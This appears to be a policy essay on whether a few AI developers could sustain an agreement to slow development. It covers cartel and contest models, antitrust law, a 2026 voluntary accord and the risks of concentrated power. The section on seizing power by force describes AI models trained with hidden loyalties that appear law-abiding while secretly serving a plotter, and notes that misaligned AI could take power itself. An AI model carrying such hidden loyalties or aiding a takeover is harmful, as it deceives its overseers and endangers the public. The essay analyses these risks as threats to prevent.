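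In the textbook cartel model, N equal firms charge the monopoly price and split a monthly profit of M equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of M for one month, after which every firm cuts its price to cost and no firm makes a profit again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a pound of next month's profit, allowing for the wait and the chance that the market will have ended by then. Keeping the agreement is worth (M/N)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth M, so the cartel holds if δ is at least 1 − 1/N.

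If cheating goes unpunished for L months, the cheater collects M each month, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/N. The last column of the table gives the longest delay a cartel can survive when δ is 0.95.

| Firms | Lowest δ, if punishment follows after one month | Longest delay before punishment, if δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 13.5 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 7.9 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.4 months |
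| 10 | 0.90 | 2.1 months |

With a delay of six months, for example, δ^L is 0.735, which is enough to sustain an agreement among three firms (the threshold is 0.667) but not four (0.75). If punishment came after one month, the same δ would sustain an agreement among as many as 20 firms. Having few firms therefore helps most when cheating takes a long time to detect.

A cartel can also fail because firms won't join. Reinhard Selten (1973) studied this in *A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition, Where 4 Are Few and 6 Are Many*, where agreements bind every firm that signs but no firm has to sign. Suppose a cartel of the whole market would earn 100. In a simple market of this kind, a single firm that stays out and adjusts its output to the cartel's earns 25. With three firms, each member earns 33, so all of them join. With four, a firm earns 25 whether it joins or is the only one to stay out.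 With five, each member earns only 20, so each firm would rather be the outsider.

The limit was even lower in laboratory markets. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had volunteers play firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three usually produced about as much as theory predicts for firms acting independently. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced even more than the theory predicts.

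Those volunteers couldn't talk to one another. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) compared markets with and without communication, and found that talking raised profits in groups of every size tested, most of all in medium-sized ones. An agreement among four or five developers may therefore depend heavily on their being allowed to talk, which antitrust law restricts.

### A prize for the first and ruin for everyone

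A developer that secretly speeds up may gain a lead that its rivals can't take away by retaliating. If being first settles the contest, they will also have no later chance to punish it. In a price cartel, by contrast, rivals can win back the customers they lose to a firm that undercuts them.

The stricter the agreement, the more tempting it is to break. By Gan's contest formula, if one of three equal developers ignored an agreed three-month wait, it would gain three months on the others and raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to about 38 per cent. If the three had agreed to the nearly complete halt that Gan's common rule requires, a developer that went back to full speed would finish about 51 months early, and its chance would rise to about 96 per cent. The strict agreement prevents far more danger, but it also needs far better policing than a modest limit, which has some chance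 of lasting on trust.

The shared hazard makes an agreement easier to keep in one way and harder in another. A developer has a reason not to cheat even if nobody would notice, because its own models add to the danger. But the natural punishment for cheating is to race, which exposes the punisher to the same catastrophe. The others might decide that it is safer to let a cheater keep a small lead than to race. A developer that expects this has less to fear from being caught.

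Cheating is also easier to hide than it is in a price-fixing agreement. A company that breaks a price-fixing agreement has to offer a discount to at least one customer before it benefits, whereas an AI developer can train a model internally for months.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a contract or a government. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

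The frontier is the capability level of the more capable firm. While it is at or below the threshold, neither firm faces any risk. Above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold, and a firm that pauses above it remains exposed until safety catches up.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms advance equally, each firm's profits grow at rate α − β. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

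Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may keep racing for a while, but then stops and waits for its rival or for safety to catch up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, move along it at speed g if they are on it, and pause if they are slightly above it. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

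Whether these strategies are stable depends on the hazard λ, which we assume for simplicity is the same at every distance above the threshold. If both firms race instead of moving along the threshold at speed g, the growth of each firm's profits rises by (1 − g)(α − β), but both are exposed to λ. If λ is smaller than that gain, both firms prefer to race, and no agreement can keep them from doing so.

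The second cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of growth and avoids λ for as long as it stays ahead. If λ exceeds (1 − g)α, the leader gains by slowing even though its rival keeps racing. The table applies both cutoffs to an example with α = 2 and β = 1.

| Hazard | Stable behaviour | If safety moves at half of full speed | If safety moves at nine-tenths |
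|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Middle | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| High | Pacing only | Above 1.0 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because firms then lose less by keeping to the safe speed. Patience also helps if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race.

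The middle range is a stag hunt, in which both firms earn more if both pace themselves, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing. The slowdown improves safety only briefly, uses up the lead and leaves the firm earning about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make a purely profit-seeking firm race. The range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more each firm's progress hurts the other's business, the more often the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

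These results qualify Tan's conclusion that greater danger does not deter any developer. In this model, the leader can lower the hazard for a time by slowing down, so it slows down when the hazard is high enough.

If the threshold is too far behind, however, waiting means giving up so much growth, and spending so many months exposed to models that are already dangerous, that the leader prefers to race permanently. If this is right, developers are more likely to restrain themselves early, before their models are far ahead of safety research, than after several alarming accidents.

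Restraint between firms also may not make the public as safe as it wants to be, because the firms weigh only their own losses. Fudenberg and Koh find cases in which firms do better by taking turns at risky development than by staying on the threshold. Such an agreement would be durable and profitable, but less safe than pacing.

### Hidden models

So far, we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, so a cheater gains nothing before the other responds. This is why pacing can hold throughout the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a model stays hidden inside the company for a time L before release. A firm can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can race in response, but neither firm can exceed full speed, so the lead is permanent.

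Pacing still fails at low hazard and survives at high hazard, whatever the lag. In the middle range, it survives only up to a maximum lag, which can be calculated from the paper's formulas. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.6, β is 0.4, safety moves at half of full speed and profits are discounted at 25 per cent a year. The middle range then runs from a hazard of 0.10 to 0.30 a year.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
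|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 8 months |
| 0.15 | 20 months |
| 0.20 | 44 months |

The exact numbers of months mean little because they depend on made-up profits, so the pattern is more useful. Firms can tolerate very little secrecy when the danger only just outweighs the gain from racing, but a lot when the danger is clearly greater. Real developers disagree about the danger, and the one with the lowest estimate has the strongest reason to cheat, so its estimate largely determines how much secrecy the group can tolerate.

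AI companies are quite secretive. The public learned what OpenAI's unreleased model could do only through the July break-in, and learned of Anthropic's speed-up only in November. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm would gain by committing to reveal its internal progress if its rival did the same. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could make this possible.

The model also assumes that a hidden AI system brings neither profit nor risk before its release. The July break-in contradicts the assumption about risk. If hidden systems are dangerous, a cheater bears some of the danger straight away, which should make it a little more careful. But a hidden system can also help to build the next one. The cheater's lead would then grow faster than (1 − g)L, and the longest tolerable lag would be shorter than the formulas imply.

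### A third firm or a newcomer

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it can't show that two firms would keep an agreement better than five. A rough extension suggests that the number of firms need not change the cutoffs. If a firm's profit depends on its rivals' average capability, joint racing still adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and a leader that slows alone still gives up (1 − g)α.

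The number of developers would matter more to what firms know about each other and expect from each other. In the middle range, as in any stag hunt, each additional rival makes it harder to trust that all of them will hold back. Each one also adds another set of hidden projects to watch for.

A third developer further behind creates a different problem. When the two leaders are level at the safety threshold, it can race towards them without adding to the hazard, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. Once it overtakes them, their restraint no longer lowers the risk. The leaders need it to join the agreement before then, but Selten's result suggests that it may prefer to stay out while others bear the burden of going slowly. On the earlier estimates for open-weight models, leaders moving at half speed would have about six to twenty months to persuade it.

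An agreement among the leaders would last longer if they could keep newcomers out, for example by controlling chips or buying promising start-ups. But that would entrench the leaders, which is what critics of pacing fear. The two-firm model avoids this trade-off only because it has no new entrants.

### The White House accord

The closest the developers have come to an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, President Trump signed it with senior executives of five American developers and Nvidia, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI instead of Altman. No Chinese developer signed, nor did the smaller firms that had complained to NPR.

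The first of the accord's four layers of control is the most specific. Each company will monitor its models during training and after release, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It will also ensure that they don't break into technical systems, a promise evidently made in response to the summer's accidents. An internal team and an outside auditor will check these controls, and a board committee will make sure that the company fixes any problems.

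An audit that covers training could in principle reveal a secret acceleration. But the accord doesn't limit speed, so an auditor would have no breach to report. It also sets no penalties. The audit reports go to the company's own board, and Gan notes that the companies don't have to publish the results, so rivals may learn nothing from them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so even published results might be hard to compare.

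The accord is therefore poor evidence on whether a few developers can keep an agreement to slow down, since they haven't yet made one. It brings them together regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. They could also give competitors an occasion for discussions that the law forbids. The text leans towards separate responsibility: "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". That is close to the positions of David Sacks and the consumers suing the companies.

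### The consumers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed their suit on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they allege the companies' coordination began with the July letter and took place mainly on 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay. They say slower development harms them by making their subscriptions worth less.

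CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency for rules.

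The case is at an early stage. Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October. In November a judge refused to let it separate, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to anything.

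Proving an agreement may be difficult. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Rivals that merely behave alike don't break it, and in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that point to an actual agreement. Public statements of support on the same day suggest an agreement, but the companies have since behaved like firms acting separately. They kept releasing products, and OpenAI and Anthropic paused at different times and for different stated reasons.

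In a reply to Amodei quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. A plaintiff might take this as a promise to coordinate without permission, but it reads more naturally as a promise to admit evaluators, which a company can do alone.

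The law therefore leaves room for tacit restraint, in which rivals hold back without a contract because each expects the others to retaliate if it doesn't. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do this. But in laboratory experiments, this kind of cooperation broke down once there were more than two or three firms, and in March a senior White House official, Ryan Baasch, counted at least five frontier AI developers. Baasch, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), thought concentration was not a problem, because the developers overtake one another every week. If they agreed to stop doing so, his case for leaving the industry alone would be much weaker.

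### Would a safety agreement be legal?

Lawfare explains that courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide markets as illegal regardless of their effects, but judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. That rule weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Nicholas Felstead, a researcher in AI law, lists kinds of cooperation that laboratories might want, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, sharing computing power for safety work, setting standards, and pausing development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The first four look like ordinary joint research and standard-setting, but a pause looks more like an agreement to restrict output. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause this summer, Felstead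 warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent it.

The US government has treated an agreement to slow research as an offence before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. The carmakers were delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI developers would be delaying a hazard, but AI subscribers could argue that the companies in both cases had agreed not to compete on better products.

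A pause might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for public safety, and held that the rule of reason concerns only the effect on competition. The plaintiffs' argument against the AI companies closely resembles the Court's reasoning. A pause would be easier to defend if it made the product better for customers, for instance by preventing the release of a model that might attack their systems. It is not clear that a court could consider the argument that a pause lowers the chance of human extinction, however sound that argument is.

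Joint research and standard-setting carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argues that courts should ordinarily judge safety testing and standard-setting under the rule of reason, with explicit legal protection where appropriate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to apply that rule to qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies. For those that notify the authorities, the Act also limits liability to actual rather than triple damages.

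Uncertainty about antitrust law can still discourage cooperation that is probably legal. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. The International Center for Law & Economics, citing a *Lawfare* analysis, told the antitrust agencies that legal worries may hinder joint tests of unreleased models. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, unreleased models are the ones rivals most need to see for restraint to last.

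### The cartel charge

The American Conservative goes further than the plaintiffs and argues that the proposal is a cartel. Frontier companies spend heavily to keep up with one another and lose money doing so. If they all slowed down, each could cut its spending without fearing that a rival would overtake it. The magazine compares Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver with the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which let American industries write their own codes of competition. It also cites the railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could offer a secret discount.

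The railway comparison is a good illustration of Stigler's point about sealed bids. The openness that lets developers verify a safety agreement would also let them police a commercial one. An outside evaluator who reports on training runs might be harmless, but one who passed on prices or product plans would help the developers collude.

The financial motive is also real, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. A company that sincerely feared its own models and one that wanted to save money would both ask for a common limit on training. A limit on how fast models improve leaves companies free to compete on price and service. Gan points out that it would also free computing power to serve customers, so subscribers might get more out of today's models while they waited longer for better ones. But if the companies also sought limits on prices, on their customers' choice of supplier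 or on new entrants, safety would be a much less convincing explanation.

### What a statute could change

Amodei has asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which Congress could grant by law. A waiver would remove the legal risk of talking, and judging by the laboratory evidence, talking could help four or five developers a great deal. But a waiver wouldn't reveal a hidden model, punish a cheater or oblige anyone to take part. If Congress also let the companies sign contracts that courts would enforce, members would keep their word, but a firm may do better by never joining, as Selten described.

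Official guidance would achieve less. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, and Felstead wants new guidance as well as legislation. A company can also ask the department whether it would challenge a particular plan. But such assurances restrain only the government. Private consumers brought the present suit, and they could have done so even if the department had approved every conversation.

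A law that itself limited how fast developers could advance AI would do much more. Developers would no longer need an agreement with one another, and the consumers now suing them say they don't object to such rules. The law would also bind domestic companies that refused to join an agreement, and it could deter violations with fines instead of the threat of a race, which endangers everyone. The claim that a few developers keep an agreement better than many would then matter much less.

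Even if a law required the slowdown, inspectors would still have to find hidden training runs, though this would be less work with fewer companies to inspect. The law would not cover foreign developers. The administration that would have to enforce it has so far preferred a voluntary accord, although the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Turning the accord's four layers into law would only make the audits compulsory, and each company could still develop AI as fast as it liked.

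## What a few developers could do with their power

Even if every developer obeyed the slowdown, the rest of the world would depend on the few leading ones. Critics fear that these companies, or a government that controls them, could use their control of advanced AI to gain three kinds of power over people. Power over markets lets a company charge more, offer less or shut out rivals. Power over politics and public information lets its holder influence what voters and officials believe and which laws pass. Power by force makes people obey regardless of what they believe. Having one kind doesn't guarantee having another. For example, a company can dominate its market for decades without gaining the power to arrest people.

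The argument that a small field leads to abuse has four premises.

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it a large advantage over everyone else.
2. The fewer developers there are, the larger each one's share of that advantage.
3. A small group in control of a developer could use its share to abuse power or seize more.
4. Nobody may be able to undo the result.

The size of the advantage depends on how capable AI becomes. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI would add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth, in which case concentration would hardly matter. That estimate came before AI began to speed up its own development. At the other extreme, Korinek and Vipra consider AI that can do any mental work. The market for AI would then be the entire economy, and they expect whoever controls the AI to gain unprecedented power. The advantage also lasts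 only until others catch up, so a developer three months ahead has about three months to exploit its lead, unless it uses that time to stop its rivals.

Premise 2 holds for shares of the frontier, since one of two equal developers has half and one of five has a fifth. But a larger share doesn't always mean more power. A company with half of a field whose AI capabilities have stayed near today's level may be less dangerous than one with a fifth of a field that has raced to superintelligence.

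### Power over markets

In a standard model of oligopoly, N firms with equal costs sell the same product and each decides how much to supply. If demand falls linearly as the price rises, the mark-up over cost is 2/(N + 1) of a monopolist's mark-up. Some customers who would have paid more than the cost go without, which loses 1/(N + 1)² of the most value the market could create.

| Developers | Mark-up, compared with a monopolist's | Share of possible value lost |
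|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 25% |
| Two | 67% | 11% |
| Three | 50% | 6% |
| Five | 33% | 3% |

The second and third developers bring most of the benefit of competition. If firms compete on price instead, and customers see their products as interchangeable, two are enough to bring the price down to cost. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to this. Although there were only a few leaders, their prices barely covered the cost of producing each answer, and OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

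Korinek and Vipra worried more that the market might tip, which happens when one firm's lead keeps attracting customers until it has nearly all of them. In September 2023, they described OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. That lead in capability did not last, and by November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4. Sales were more concentrated than capability. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, and OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue a year later.

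Korinek and Vipra are also concerned about vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as data centres, models and the applications built on them. Such a company could give its own applications the newest model before giving competitors access. Korinek and Vipra list Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia among the investors in leading laboratories. They also describe deals that amount to takeovers without being formal acquisitions. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. There was also hardly any competition in data-centre graphics chips, where one estimate that year put Nvidia's market share at 98 per cent. If five developers share investors and a chip supplier, they are not fully independent of one another.

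If AI comes to do most mental work, a leading developer's market power may be harder to reverse than other companies'. Market power is usually reversible because a court can break up a monopoly and a new technology can overtake it. But in this case the court, the ministry that enforces its ruling and the newspapers that report on it would all be customers of the company they were trying to restrain.

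### Power over politics and public information

Like any rich company, an AI developer can spend money on lobbying and campaigns. If people ask its models for advice, it can also influence them more directly. Suppose that 40 per cent of voters consult one developer's assistant, and that its slanted answers lead 3 in 100 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves the margin between the candidates by 2.4 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. If only 8 per cent of voters use the assistant, the same slant moves the margin by about half a point.

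Competition helps here, partly because different developers' slants may cancel out. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that rivals also have the technical skill and the motive to expose a developer's malpractice. They add that a developer with competitors has more reason to show that its systems serve the public and not just their maker.

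Even without help from a rival, outsiders can catch crude bias in a public model by asking it the same question many times in different words. A slant that appeared only in answers to undecided voters in a few districts would be much harder to find. A monopolist could also keep its most persuasive system for its own use, where outsiders couldn't test it.

### Seizing power by force

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, such as a company's executives or a head of state and a few aides, could use AI to take over a country. It describes three routes, which the same plotters could combine.

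A few developers could use their AI systems to replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to shoot, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and if enough of them do, the ruler will fall. If AI systems can do these jobs and obey a single person, people can no longer bring that person down by refusing to cooperate.

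Someone who doesn't yet rule could use an AI model with hidden loyalties to seize power. A developer could train the model to appear to follow the law while secretly serving that person. If AI does most of the work of building new AI, the model could pass that loyalty on to its successors. The plotter wouldn't need to control every military system, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not step in.

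Plotters who head a project could also restrict its best systems to themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then use these systems for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, while everyone who might resist would have weaker tools.

Having more developers would help most against exclusive access to AI, because a rival could supply comparable systems to the people under threat. It would also help against hidden loyalties if rivals could inspect each other's models. It would help least against the risk from replacing soldiers and officials with AI, which depends mainly on how many of them a government replaces and whose orders the AI systems follow.

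All three routes face practical obstacles. Software alone cannot occupy a building, and armies may be slow to give AI control of weapons. A government can buy its military AI from several suppliers and test it before use. A developer's staff can report a plot, although fewer of them would know about it if AI were doing most of their work.

The plotters must also trust their AI, and methods for making AI reliably obey anyone remain imperfect. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotter would have to rely on AI systems to seize control and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one could cause the loss of human control that pacing aims to prevent, so concentrated power threatens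 safety as well as contestability.

It is hard to judge whether such a takeover would last. Dictatorships have ended when soldiers refused orders, when rulers died without an accepted heir, and when foreign armies invaded. An obedient AI workforce would not refuse orders and could keep serving whichever heir the ruler chose, but foreign rivals with their own AI would still be a threat. A permanent dictatorship is therefore most plausible if one country is far ahead of the rest in AI.

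### One developer, two, three or five

*AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single dominant project, suggests that having multiple projects would remove much of the concern.

 

How much they would remove depends on whether rivals could actually stop an abuse.

Suppose the leaders of each developer have a 5 per cent chance of trying to seize power, and each rival independently has a chance b of stopping them. With n developers, an attempt succeeds with probability (1 − b)^(n − 1). The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

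| Chance that each rival stops an attempt | One developer | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 8% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |

Each new developer might try to seize power, but it might also resist another developer's attempt. Going from n developers to n + 1 lowers the risk only if b, the chance that one developer stops another, is above roughly 1/(n + 1). A second developer therefore helps only if it has a better than even chance of stopping the first, while a third needs only about a one-in-three chance of stopping each of the others. Those chances depend on how close the developers are. Four followers two years behind the leader offer much less protection than one that is two months behind.

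The developers might also share power instead of checking each other. If each has a 5 per cent chance of joining a plot and they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is 1 in 400 with two developers, 1 in 8,000 with three and about 1 in 3 million with five. Real developers share investors, suppliers and fears, so their decisions would not be independent, and the true chances are higher. But a plot among five still needs more people to keep the secret than a plot between two, and any one of the five could profit by exposing it.

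A second developer adds much less protection if both answer to the same government. It can still restrain the first developer's executives, but a head of state who wants to use AI to seize power may need only one willing supplier. If each developer independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agrees is 20 per cent with one developer, 36 per cent with two, 49 per cent with three and 67 per cent with five. The developers that refused could help courts, legislators and loyal soldiers to resist, but only if the law, or being in another country, prevented the government from seizing their systems or ordering them to stop.

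### A single national or allied project

Merging all frontier work in the West into one project would be the extreme case of concentration. Forethought sets out two arguments for doing so. A lone project would have no Western competitor to race against. Its models' weights would also be harder to steal, because it would have fewer security systems to defend and probably government help in defending them.

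Merging AI developers into a single project may reduce racing and improve security less than it seems. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could reduce racing between companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, such as winning customers who prefer safer products. A single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

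The harms would fall mainly on people outside the merged project. Without competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. No Western rival would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in its AI. The project would probably also be closer to the government than any of several companies could be, because the president would not have to divide limited attention among them. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

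That guess depends partly on a belief that misaligned AI has a less than 10 per cent chance of causing disaster. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of losing control by a quarter but add five percentage points to the risk of dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. The merger is then worthwhile only if the original risk of losing control is above 20 per cent. The case for merging would therefore be strong at the 75 per cent in Gan's main example, but would fail at 10 per cent.

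*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a project that would include more countries. The United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies would pay for huge computing clusters and train frontier models together, much as several countries developed the F-35 fighter. Licensed companies in the member countries could adapt the models and sell access to them. If a pilot went well, the partnership would absorb the remaining frontier projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership.

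Belfield ranks this partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile races and resistance to misuse. A national project comes first on security, and private projects come first on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's judgements, but the reasoning about misuse is plausible. A president would find it harder to use a project for a secret purpose if several governments and companies had to know what it was doing.

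Belfield nevertheless expects the US government to make the decisions, while its allies receive notice or give advice. The allies' main protection would be the threat to leave, which gives them some leverage because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry. That threat would be strongest while the project still needed their chips, but allies would most need protection after the project had built AI powerful enough to misuse, when the threat would be weakest.

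A single project could accept limits on its power. Forethought suggests restricting it to the first stage of training and to safety testing, letting private companies sell the finished services, and forbidding it to lobby or invest in the media. But these limits would rest on policy, and a monopoly can withdraw access once it feels strong enough to ignore the rules. A company with competitors has to offer good access to survive.

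### Concentration without a slowdown

Supporters of pacing can reply that the cost of frontier models made the field small without any slowdown. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, blames the incentives of a few organizations as well as cost, and points out that universities that produced much of the founding research can no longer afford to work at the frontier. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* likewise found that the list of leading companies had changed little in two years, despite a wave of promising challengers. The critics' complaint is therefore fair only against a rule that holds followers back.

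A fast race might also end with a single winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) describes a long-standing view in AI safety that the first superintelligence will take control of everything. On that view, the best strategy is to build it first, compromising on safety only as much as winning requires, while trying to slow the race where possible. Someone who believes this expects competition to produce the most extreme concentration of power.

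When AI improves faster, a short lead can give a developer a larger advantage. If the amount of useful work a developer's AI can do doubles every year, a three-month lead lets it do about 19 per cent more than a rival's AI. If that amount doubles every month, the same lead lets it do eight times as much. Slowing the leaders down shrinks this advantage even if the number of developers stays the same.

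Other rules could limit a lead directly. Forethought suggests that the leading developer could be required to offer cheap access to models near the frontier, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Rivals would never be more than about a year behind if it grew tenfold a year, or about a month behind if it grew tenfold in a month. In the faster case, the gap in capability might still be dangerous.

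### How *AI 2040: Plan A* would spread power

The most detailed plan for a slowdown that spreads power is *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan aims to slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. An interview by Rodriguez and Cox includes the argument that the plan is needed partly because an AI monopoly or oligopoly would be "terrible".

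In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how it would work. The United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that the two countries would raise together, and people everywhere could use the results. In the mid-2030s development would pause when AI systems were about as capable as the most capable humans. Those systems would spend years on safety research before anyone built superintelligence, around 2040.

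The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would spread power mainly through what it calls total research transparency. Companies would have to reveal nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments almost immediately, but they would keep their models' weights secret, so outsiders could not download and misuse finished models. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and experiment on the newest models. Followers could then copy each advance, which would remove much of the reason to race, as full publication does in Gan's model.

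Transparency would weaken two of the routes to a coup. Exclusive access would be harder to keep if other companies could catch up, and hidden loyalties would be harder to instil if outsiders could study how a model learned. Transparency would do less to stop a government from replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI. The plan would address that only once people fully trusted AI, perhaps around 2040. They would then give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons so that it could refuse to help with a coup, which would protect them only if their trust was justified.

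Openness would also help secret projects. By the plan's rough estimate, 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under total transparency, compared with 47 per cent if auditors filtered what left the data centres and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave or communicate. The plan accepts the leaks on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Officials who can consult only a company's own staff get biased advice. Experts from rival companies would be better at exposing a competitor's recklessness, but they would share its dislike of industry-wide rules.

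One reader told the AI Futures Project that publishing research freely could help someone find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. He would restrict its spread instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

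Getting companies to agree may be harder still. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, notes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system of outside auditors. Auditors could detect a company breaking the rules, but they would not help followers catch up unless they published its methods, so power would spread much less than under total transparency.

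A different criticism is that the plan would create more developers but leave two governments in charge of them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that alarms American regulators, and the American and Chinese leaders settle the matter through bargaining and threats. If they failed to agree, each country could destroy the other's computing capacity but would lose its own. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present one, and invited better proposals.

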